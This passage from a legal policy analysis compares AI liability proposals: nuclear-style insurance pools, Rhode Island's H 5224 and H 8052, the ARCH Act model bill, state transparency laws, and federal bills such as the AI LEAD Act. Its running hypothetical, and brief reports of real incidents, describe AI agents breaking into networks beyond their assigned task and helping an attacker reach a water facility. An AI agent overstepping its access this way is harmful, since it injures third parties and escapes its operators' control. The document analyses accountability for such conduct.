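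In the earlier example, a developer's agent broke into 200 cold-storage warehouses and caused $3.5 billion in physical harm. Under the judge's ruling, the victims recovered about 71 cents on the dollar from the developer's $2 billion in assets and $500 million in insurance. If a pool funded equally by the developer and its four competitors had covered the losses above the same insurance, the victims would have been compensated in full. The developer would have paid only $600 million and stayed in business, but its competitors would have paid a combined $2.4 billion for an accident they did not cause.

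### Proposals to copy the nuclear scheme

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) sets out a detailed version for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. The definition of a Critical AI Occurrence might depend on the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or the target, such as critical infrastructure.

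Trout argues that liability alone will not make developers careful enough, because a company cannot pay more than it has. He also thinks the companies most willing to build dangerous models tend to be those that most underestimate the danger. Compulsory insurance would make them pay a premium now, based on somebody else's estimate of the risk. Insurers would have reason to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done.

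He also describes how the nuclear industry regulates itself. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from accidents. The institute once helped force out a utility's chief executive by telling the utility's board and the government about warnings the company had ignored. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a similar insurer owned by frontier AI companies. The insurer would enforce standards, have companies review each other's incidents and pool spending on safety research.

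*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise treats nuclear power as the closest parallel for frontier AI, but it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. That uncertainty affects how a statute is drafted as well as how coverage is priced. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that companies and insurers could disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much coverage incidents of different severity require. Trout's definition would invite such disputes because it includes disasters that nearly happened. Under Price-Anderson, the commission makes the final decision on whether an event is an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and Congress would have to give some agency the same authority over AI incidents.

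Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay their full cost. Supporters answer that the act gives victims a more reliable source of money than an ordinary lawsuit would. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and, according to media reports, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Price-Anderson would cap liability for a similar accident in the United States at $47.8 billion.

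Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what any company pays, so a statutory cap set well above the developer's assets, with insurance up to that amount, would make the developer pay for more of the risk than it does now. This is a good answer for a developer with $2 billion in assets. But a cap would have to be enormous to exceed the assets of a company as rich as Google, and any lower cap would protect money that victims could otherwise have collected. Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that it would mainly reduce their activity.

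Private insurers probably would not sell anything close to that much coverage. After almost seven decades of insuring nuclear plants, they offer $500 million per site. The owner of a single reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for this, or roughly 0.2 percent of the coverage. At the same rate, $200 billion of coverage would cost $440 million a year, and insurers would surely charge more for a risk they understand less well. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI. Trout expects the government to cover the largest losses, which would raise the objection about subsidies again.

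A low insurance limit would also weaken the insurer's role as a private regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that nuclear insurers work hard to price the risk at each site and appear to succeed, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

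Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a smaller step. The federal government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require similar estimates for the most severe AI risks. Congress could order these estimates without deciding who should be liable, and later use them to set a cap or the size of a fund.

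## State bills that would make AI developers strictly liable

Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that would make AI developers strictly liable, but none has passed. The bills contain no industry fund, compulsory insurance or damages cap like those Congress created for nuclear power. They would mainly determine who owes money to whom when an AI model injures somebody.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for any state to adopt. The bill applies only after a catastrophe, but it applies even when a user misuses the AI model. The Rhode Island and New York bills cover accidents of any size if the user was not at fault.

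### Judging the model as if it were human

Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced Rhode Island's H 8052 in February 2026. The operative text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) takes up less than two pages. Except in defamation cases, it would make developers liable for injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" if two conditions hold:

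- An AI system caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it.
- The user did not intend that conduct or bring it about through negligence, and neither did any intermediary that modified the system.

Under H 8052, a developer can be liable however careful it was, but only if the model did something a careful human would not have done. The closest familiar rule makes an employer pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer hired and supervised that employee well. Strict liability for blasting goes further, because the blaster pays even if everyone on the crew made no mistakes. If a delivery robot dents a parked car while swerving to avoid a child, and a careful human driver would have done the same, H 8052 gives the car's owner no claim.

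Many crimes and intentional torts depend on what the wrongdoer meant to do, a test that is hard to apply to software. Under H 8052, if a person who acted as the AI system did would have had the necessary mental state, the court presumes that the system had it too. In the ammonia case, a person who broke into a warehouse's network and took over its computers would almost certainly have meant to, so the court would presume that the system did too.

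The developer can try to rebut the presumption but cannot argue that AI systems have no mental states. It is hard to see what evidence would rebut it, though perhaps the developer could show that someone had falsely told the agent that the warehouse had given permission, since a human misled in the same way would also have lacked intent.

The condition about users would be harder for the neighbor to meet. The developer would argue that the software firm had carelessly given the agent too much access. If the jury agreed that the break-in resulted from that carelessness, the developer would owe her nothing under the bill, even if it was much more to blame than the firm. She would then have to sue the firm, which might have little money. The bill does not specify who must prove that the user was careful, but plaintiffs normally have to prove the conditions of their own claims. The warehouse's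 poor security would not defeat her claim in the same way, because the warehouse was neither a user nor an intermediary.

### Defenses that reach beyond the bill

H 8052 gives developers two defenses. A developer avoids liability if it proves that its model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. It also avoids liability by proving a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model performed worse than its user intended or expected, in a way that would not be a tort or crime if a person had done the same.

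These defenses add little protection against the new claim, because a plaintiff who has proved that the model's conduct would be negligent in a human has already shown that the model fell below the human standard. But the bill also makes both absolute defenses to liability "under the common law or existing statutes", where they could matter a great deal.

H 8052 is meant to help victims, but it could take away claims they already have. Suppose a developer sells a model that reads X-rays, although the developer's own tests show that it misses far too many tumors in older patients. The model then misses one patient's tumor, which a careful radiologist might also have missed. Today she could sue over the developer's decision to ignore its tests, or over a defect in the model. Under H 8052, the developer could defeat both claims by proving that the model met the standard of a careful radiologist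 in her case. The same defense would apply to a common-law claim for abnormally dangerous activity.

How often this would happen depends on how courts resolve a drafting mistake. The defenses apply to a "covered model or covered model derivative", but H 8052 defines neither term. A judge could read the terms to cover every AI system, borrow a definition from an earlier version of the bill, or decide that the defenses apply to nothing. The last reading seems unlikely, because courts try to give every clause some effect. The same terms appear in the definition of fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data), so it is also unclear which companies become developers by fine-tuning somebody else's model.

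### The 2025 version and New York's copy

H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. Smaller changes produced a "derivative", for which the original developer apparently remained responsible.

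These definitions had their own gap. A fine-tuned model counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million, so a company that spent $5 million on fine-tuning would have made neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it had also combined the model with other software.

Only people who were not using the model could sue under H 5224. The 2026 bill drops that limit. It also drops the size thresholds, so it applies to anyone who trains an AI system.

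The rule on users also changed. Under the 2025 text, the developer avoided liability if the user could reasonably have anticipated the model's conduct. If a firm knew that agents occasionally break into other networks but acted reasonably in using one with ordinary precautions, the developer would avoid liability under the 2025 text but not under the 2026 text. H 5224's defenses applied only to the new strict liability claim, not to common-law claims.

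New York's Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act follows the 2025 text. According to *NY A08833*, a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill covers injuries to non-users from models that cost over $100 million and exceed a computing threshold. It has the same presumption about mental states and much the same defenses. Its only sponsor introduced it in June 2025, and its last recorded step was a referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee on January 7, 2026.

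The Rhode Island bills also stalled in committee. A House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study on February 11, 2025, thirteen days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224*. The Senate version, S 0358, which had nine sponsors, was also held for further study that March, according to BillTrack50. The House committee made the same recommendation for H 8052 on March 26, 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *RI H8052*. Rhode Island committees routinely hold bills after a first hearing and can take them up again, but there is no sign that they returned to any of these.

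### Declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous

The Future of Life Institute has long wanted a statute on abnormally dangerous AI. In recommendations on the U.S. Senate's AI plans, it called for strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems (Future of Life Institute, 2024). It argued that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risks of these systems because nobody can anticipate them all. For somewhat less capable systems, it suggested presuming negligence unless the developer proved otherwise.

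The 2026 model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, keeps only the strict liability. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law. A judge would no longer have to weigh section 520's six factors or decide whether frontier AI is in common usage. The developer then owes compensation for all "catastrophic harm" that the model causes, which means harm that results in at least one of the following:

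- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or from twelve months of a single developer's models operating. Property damage is also totaled over twelve months, but the text does not limit the total to damage from one developer's models.

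Unlike the Rhode Island bills, the ARCH Act has no exception for a user who breaks the law. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, gives AI helping to develop a bioweapon as an example of what can go wrong. By passing the bill, the legislature would thus settle the issue that the handgun plaintiffs lost in court. A developer could not argue that its model had acted on its own or contrary to its design, but it could still argue that a terrorist, not the model, had caused the deaths, because the bill does not define causation.

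The ARCH Act has no damages cap and does not require insurance, so it gives victims a stronger claim than the nuclear scheme does but much less certainty of payment.

The state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. It is unclear what would count as a violation, because the strict liability section does not forbid anything. A developer whose model caused 100 deaths would owe compensation without having broken a rule.

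### Chains, open weights and contracts

If several companies worked on a model that causes a catastrophe, the ARCH Act would make all the frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of the original model, any developer that substantially fine-tuned it, and any that released its weights (the trained parameters), but it excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote. The liable developers would divide the damages among themselves according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

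The act also covers only frontier developers. Removing the safety training from an open-weight model takes little computing power, and a small company that did so would not be liable under the act, however reckless it had been. Its victims could still sue the company for negligence, but only the original developer would face strict liability.

Under a special rule for open-weight releases, the developer is liable for five years after the release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the released model or a model derived from it. After five years, victims might argue that the general rule still applies, because it has no time limit and the chain of development includes companies that released weights. The developer would reply that this reading makes the five-year limit pointless, which seems the better argument.

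The act exempts businesses that deploy the model, cloud providers, end users, suppliers of tools and data, and universities, unless they are under common control with the developer. Exempt parties remain liable under other laws. In the ammonia case, the software firm's carelessness would therefore not protect the developer from liability, though it would under H 8052.

The act also voids any contract that requires somebody other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the act. The institute says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. But a liability insurance policy is also such a contract, and the act has no exception for insurers. A judge would probably refuse to void the policy, since the bill's findings concern business customers. An explicit exception would still be wise, because victims of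 a large accident would need the insurance money.

The institute also left "high-capability AI model" undefined. The open-weight rule and several exemptions use the term, which presumably means the same thing as "frontier AI model".

### Ninety-nine deaths and one hundred

Suppose two developers' models cause identical explosions, except that one kills 99 people and the other kills 100. Neither explosion injures 500 people, does $1 billion in damage or disrupts critical infrastructure. Each death causes a loss of $5 million, and each group of families has a one-in-five chance of proving negligence.

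If two developers' AI models caused explosions that killed 100 and 99 people, with damages of $5 million per death, the first developer would owe $500 million under the ARCH Act. The second would owe $495 million only if it lost a negligence suit. With an 80 percent chance of winning, its expected liability would be $99 million. The one additional death would therefore raise expected liability by $401 million. A family's claim would be worth $5 million after the first explosion and an average of $1 million after the second.

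The twelve-month rule could later change the result. If another of the second developer's models killed one person in an unrelated accident eleven months after the explosion, the total would reach 100. The families of the first 99 victims would then seem to have strict liability claims, and the act would give them six years from discovering the injury to sue. Families who had already settled for small sums would probably have signed those claims away.

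Any numerical threshold treats some similar cases differently, but the institute chose one because it wanted strict liability only for catastrophes. A legislature could make the change at the threshold less abrupt by, for example, presuming negligence in smaller accidents, much as the institute proposed in 2024 for less capable systems.

The 99 families may also be able to avoid the threshold. The clause that declares frontier development abnormally dangerous is not limited to catastrophic harm, and another section preserves all common-law claims. The families, like the neighbor in the ammonia case, could bring a common-law claim and argue that the legislature had already decided that frontier development is abnormally dangerous. The institute evidently did not intend this, because its summary calls frontier development ultrahazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm".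 But the bill's wording favors the families, and a legislature that wanted to exclude them should put the limit in the declaration itself.

If that argument failed, plaintiffs would have to prove negligence or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's companion model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would make product claims easier to prove by designating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

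The ARCH Act is unclear about whether individual survivors can sue. It lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but one person's injuries cannot amount to 100 deaths. A court would probably let everyone injured in a qualifying event sue, including a survivor with burned lungs.

### Which models exceed the computing threshold

The ARCH Act defines a frontier developer partly as a company that has done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure is in square brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. H 5224 used the same figure.

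That figure now looks too high to cover some leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives details of how the company trains its models. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These totals include the later stages of training as well as the initial one, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

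H 5224 applied the threshold to each model separately. Most of those Claude models would therefore have been outside it, however dangerous they were.

The ARCH Act applies the threshold to the developer instead. A company that has carried out one training run above 10²⁶ operations would be liable for catastrophes caused by any frontier model it controls, including those trained with less compute. A company that had never exceeded the threshold would not be covered, even if its best model was as capable as a larger developer's. The institute's summary wrongly describes the covered models themselves as trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

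Under the act, a model also counts as a frontier model only if it can work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. The second requirement adds little in a lawsuit, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was plainly capable of it. Before an accident, though, a developer or its insurer might not know whether the act covers the model.

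Lowering the threshold would cover more companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a proposed federal safety threshold at that level could burden smaller developers. He estimated that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that this estimate is too high for many of them.

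Other measures of training have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining, the initial stage, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan would rather assess what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building new models, with independent evaluators involved. He was discussing how to pace AI development rather than liability for accidents, but a liability statute could use similar tests. The parties would then argue over the test results as well as the accident.

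### A $5 billion accident under the bills

In the earlier accident, a software firm's agent breaks into 200 cold-storage warehouses and releases ammonia. The physical harm comes to $3.5 billion, including $1 billion in property damage, and nearby businesses lose another $1.5 billion in income. Suppose 120 people die.

Under H 8052, the victims would compare the agent's conduct with a person's. A human who broke into the warehouses' computers would commit a crime, and one who did so while working on a database would not have met any professional standard of care. If the software firm was careful, the developer would owe at least $3.5 billion for the physical harm. It might also owe the lost income, because H 8052 covers "all injuries" without defining the term. The developer's assets and insurance, $2.5 billion in all, would again pay about 71 cents on the dollar on claims of $3.5 billion,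 and 50 cents on claims of $5 billion.

H 5224 would produce much the same result, but only for models above its size thresholds. Because the bill refers to the harm that an ordinary negligence claim requires, it would also make the lost income harder to recover.

Under the ARCH Act, the 120 deaths would be enough to make the developer liable if it had ever carried out a large enough training run. The victims would not have to show that the agent had behaved worse than a human or that the software firm had been careful. If the developer had built the agent on another frontier company's model, the victims could also collect from that company, which might be the only way to recover in full. It is again unclear whether they could recover lost income, because the act does not specify which losses count as part of a catastrophe.

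If only 90 people had died and fewer than 500 had been injured, the result under the ARCH Act would be uncertain. Property damage of exactly $1 billion does not "exceed" $1 billion, so the victims would have to persuade a court that 200 food warehouses were critical infrastructure. H 8052 would still apply.

If an extortionist had ordered the attack, the developer would owe nothing under either Rhode Island bill, because the user intended the harm. Under the ARCH Act it would still face liability for the 120 deaths.

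| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) | ARCH Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Those that train models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tune them at great expense | Anyone who trains an AI system; fine-tuning rule unclear | Companies with a training run above [10²⁶] operations and a model capable of catastrophe |
| **Who can sue** | Non-users | Users and non-users | Victims of a catastrophe; attorney general |
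| **User at fault** | No liability if the user intended or could have anticipated the conduct | No liability if the user intended the conduct or negligently caused it | Developer still liable |
| **Human-standard defense** | Against strict liability only | Against common-law and statutory claims too | None |
| **Cap or compulsory insurance** | None | None | None |

### What businesses told Rhode Island

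TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed both Rhode Island bills. In its letter on H 5224, TechNet (2025) called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and likely to become outdated quickly. The sponsors dropped the threshold the next year, and TechNet (2026) objected that the definition of "developer" was too broad. Both criticisms are fair. Kaplan's figures show that a size threshold can quickly go out of date, and a bill with no threshold covers a graduate student who trains a small model.

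TechNet also argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety, because careful developers would pay as much as careless ones. This argument is weak in general, because a developer that pays for every accident saves money whenever it prevents one. Judge Posner's rationale for strict liability in *Indiana Harbor* relies on that kind of incentive. TechNet's argument is stronger for a developer with so little money that a large judgment would bankrupt it anyway.

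The group attacked the defenses more successfully. It pointed out that general-purpose models do many jobs, so there is often no established human standard to compare them with. A court could find a radiologist to testify about an X-ray model, but it would struggle to find a person who does the work of an agent that runs thousands of searches a minute while writing code.

On causation, TechNet warned that injuries would be hard to trace to a specific development decision. H 8052 requires the plaintiff to connect the injury to what the AI system did, not to a decision the developer made.

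TechNet also objected that AI systems produce text from statistical patterns and have no intentions, so the presumption about mental states is a fiction. The sponsors could answer that the law uses a similar fiction when it attributes employees' intentions to their company. The bill compares the system's behavior with a person's and does not require a court to find that software has a mind. TechNet's concern about open-weight models is harder to dismiss, because a developer that published a model could be liable for an accident years later, after a careful stranger had modified it. H 8052 has no equivalent of the ARCH Act's five-year limit.

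The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), whose members include chambers of commerce and the state's bankers, argued that whoever controls a step in an AI product's development should be responsible for that step. The original developer often cannot see how a business uses its model, while the business can monitor the results. H 8052 partly reflects this idea, because it relieves the developer of liability when a user or intermediary was negligent, though not when everyone downstream was careful.

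The coalition described H 8052 as covering harm to non-users, which was true of the earlier bill, H 5224, but not of the new text. Its letter largely repeats the one the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) sent about H 5224, so it leaves out a stronger objection. Under H 8052, a small company could become a strictly liable developer by training its own model, and this could include companies like the medical-billing company, founded by two Brown University students, that the coalition praises in its letter.

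In the Rhode Island General Assembly's March 2025 press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Senator Victoria Gu said the bill focused narrowly on accidental harm that the user never intended. According to the release, without the bill victims would probably have no claim against a blameless user and would struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. Representative Carson pointed to driverless cars and to AI in finance and health care as reasons to set a minimum standard early. Gabriel Weil, then at Touro University, called the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly".

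These statements answer the complaint that developers would pay for a customer's wrongdoing, since neither Rhode Island bill requires this. They do not address open-weight models or the difficulty of finding a human standard. The sponsors do not appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 letters or explained why they extended the defenses to common-law claims.

### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

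California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers without adopting strict liability. The laws instead require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will manage the risks of its models. The institute considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

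California's law, SB 53, was the first. In July 2025, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded the bill into a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. He was following recommendations from a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the final version dropped safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

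As enacted, SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Those penalties punish a developer for violating the statute, such as by failing to publish a safety framework, and do not compensate people injured by its model. New York's law also relies on penalties that its attorney general can seek. None of the three laws appears to give accident victims a new claim for damages, whether in strict liability or negligence. The neighbor in the ammonia case would still have to sue under the common law.

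The laws could still give her evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to learn more about AI risks before writing further rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. If a developer promised in its framework to test agents for unauthorized break-ins and then skipped the tests, she could use the promise to argue negligence.

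In a strict liability case, the reports might help the plaintiff more if the developer had kept its promises, because break-ins by carefully tested agents would suggest that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

California may soon require more than disclosure from AI developers. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office announced next steps toward compulsory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would give juries in negligence cases a benchmark for judging a developer's conduct.

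Illinois legislators have also considered SB 3444, which has harm thresholds similar to the ARCH Act's but would use them to protect developers. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit lawsuits over the largest disasters instead of making them easier to win.

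## AI liability bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made four main proposals on AI liability since September 2025, and none has become law. Two would apply product liability to AI systems, so a plaintiff would usually have to prove carelessness or a defect. A third would punish developers that fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking. The fourth, Representative Lori Trahan's draft, appears to go furthest, because it would make developers pay for harm even when they took reasonable care.

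### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the first of these proposals, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, which would end the argument over whether product liability applies to them. It has no threshold for computing power or cost, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

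A developer would be liable if the plaintiff proved that one of the following caused the harm:

- a lack of reasonable care in designing the system;
- a lack of reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings;
- the system's failure to match a promise or factual statement that the developer had made about it;
- a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

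The design and warning claims are negligence claims. The claim over a broken promise does not depend on whether the developer was careful, and the bill does not expressly require the victim to have known about the promise. If the developer in the ammonia case had advertised that its agent never enters a computer without permission, the neighbor could perhaps base a claim on that statement without ever having seen it.

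The bill uses the words "strictly liable" only for the claim over a dangerous defect. The developer would owe compensation even if it had "exercised all possible care", and even if the danger appeared only through foreseeable misuse. But the bill does not specify how to prove such a defect. It attaches its main test, whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, to the negligent-design claim, with an exception if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".

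If a judge applied the same test to the strict liability claim, the two claims would differ little. Courts in some states instead ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary people expect. That test would give the neighbor a much better chance, since few people expect a database tool to break into a warehouse.

The bill would also let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects. This would help someone who cannot explain what went wrong inside a model. However, this inference also applies to the negligent-design claim, under which the neighbor would still have to show a lack of reasonable care.

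Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which are flaws in a single unit, such as the soda bottle that exploded in *Escola*. Product liability is usually strictest for these defects, but the omission matters less for AI because every copy of a model is normally the same.

### Who could sue and who might pay

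The AI LEAD Act would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue in federal court. The list leaves out companies, although the heading of the liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The bill covers financial loss, which the common-law doctrine on dangerous activities does not. But incorporated businesses that lost income in the earlier $5 billion accident apparently could not sue under the bill to recover it.

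Hugging Face would have the same problem after the July break-in. Anyone injured during a developer's internal tests would face another problem, because the bill's defect standard applies at the time of sale or distribution.

Under the bill, a business that uses an AI system (a "deployer") would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the victims cannot sue the developer because it is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may owe as much as the developer would have. The $5 billion accident would probably bankrupt the developer, and the victims could then sue the software firm, even though it had only asked for a faster database.

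The firm could demand repayment from the developer, but a bankrupt developer could not repay much. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill instead exempts such firms from its strict liability.

If both companies were at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is contradictory, since joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole harm. A court would have to decide whether each company was liable for all of the harm or only for the portion it caused.

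The bill would also apply to accidents that happened before it became law if the victim sued afterward, according to sponsors Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Families who have not yet sued over past chatbot injuries could benefit, but the bill would not cover suits already pending when it became law. Developers would probably challenge the retroactive provision as unconstitutional.

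### Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page draft of the Trump America AI Act. Its liability rules closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, judging by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The firm describes this as a move toward product liability, so "strict liability" here probably means liability for defects, not for every injury an AI system causes.

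The draft copies the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and would likewise treat a deployer as the developer if the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

Blackburn's draft would also add penalties that apply even if no one is hurt. An advanced AI developer that refused to take part in federal safety evaluations could owe at least $1 million a day. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft, Barnes & Thornburg noted two days after its release. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) singles out two federal AI plans from that spring, Blackburn's draft and the administration's National AI Legislative Framework. The framework takes a different view of liability.

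### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The neighbor in the ammonia case is such a third party. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

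That standard fits the definition of strict liability. How much the draft would help victims depends on what else they would have to prove. The word "misconduct" in its title suggests that it might, like Rhode Island's H 8052, require the agent to have done something that would be wrongful for a person to do. The neighbor could easily meet that condition, because breaking into a warehouse's network is a crime. If she also had to prove a defect, the CLAIM Act would be much closer to the AI LEAD Act.

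### Hacking by AI agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. Prosecutors who use it today must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. That is difficult when nobody at the company told the agent to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the current statute to bring charges over these hacks.

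Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, is less sure that the companies are safe. He thinks only the first developer whose agent hacked a stranger could plead ignorance, since everyone has now seen it happen several times. A court might not accept this argument, because knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing about a particular break-in.

The AI Agent Accountability Act would avoid the problem by making developers criminally and civilly liable if two conditions hold, as 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, for a Taiwanese news service:

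- The developer failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.
- It knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

Frontier developers routinely test their models for hacking ability, so they could rarely deny knowing about it. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, a question close to the one in an ordinary negligence case. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage.

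Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the developer's standard differently, as liability for "reckless design". A reckless company knows about a serious risk and ignores it, whereas a negligent one may have overlooked it. The difference matters in a criminal statute, especially since Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Both standards require fault, so in the ammonia case the developer would have a good defense if its safeguards were as thorough as its tests, and the software firm had no idea that the agent might attack anyone.

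The bill would help victims more when somebody misuses an agent. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network. Under the bill, the attacker's crime would not automatically protect a developer that had left out reasonable safeguards.

Federal and state attorneys general could enforce the new rules, but private victims might find them harder to use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue for damages, but it bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Unless the bill removes that bar, developers would cite it against anyone who sued them over missing safeguards.

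A broader draft from Senate negotiators would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care ordinarily requires reasonable care, so this too would be a fault standard.

| | AI LEAD Act | Trump America AI Act | CLAIM Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
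| **Trigger** | Physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm from an AI system | Much the same harms | Harm caused by an AI agent | Hacking by an AI agent |
| **Defendant** | Developers; deployers in some cases | Developers; deployers in some cases | Developers | Developers and operators |
| **Proof of defect or fault** | Fault, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Negligence, strict liability and warranty claims | No proof of carelessness; other conditions unclear | Fault: missing safeguards for developers, knowledge for operators |
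| **Enforcement** | Individuals, classes, federal and state attorneys general | Civil claims, plus federal penalties | Suits by people harmed | Federal and state attorneys general; private suits uncertain |
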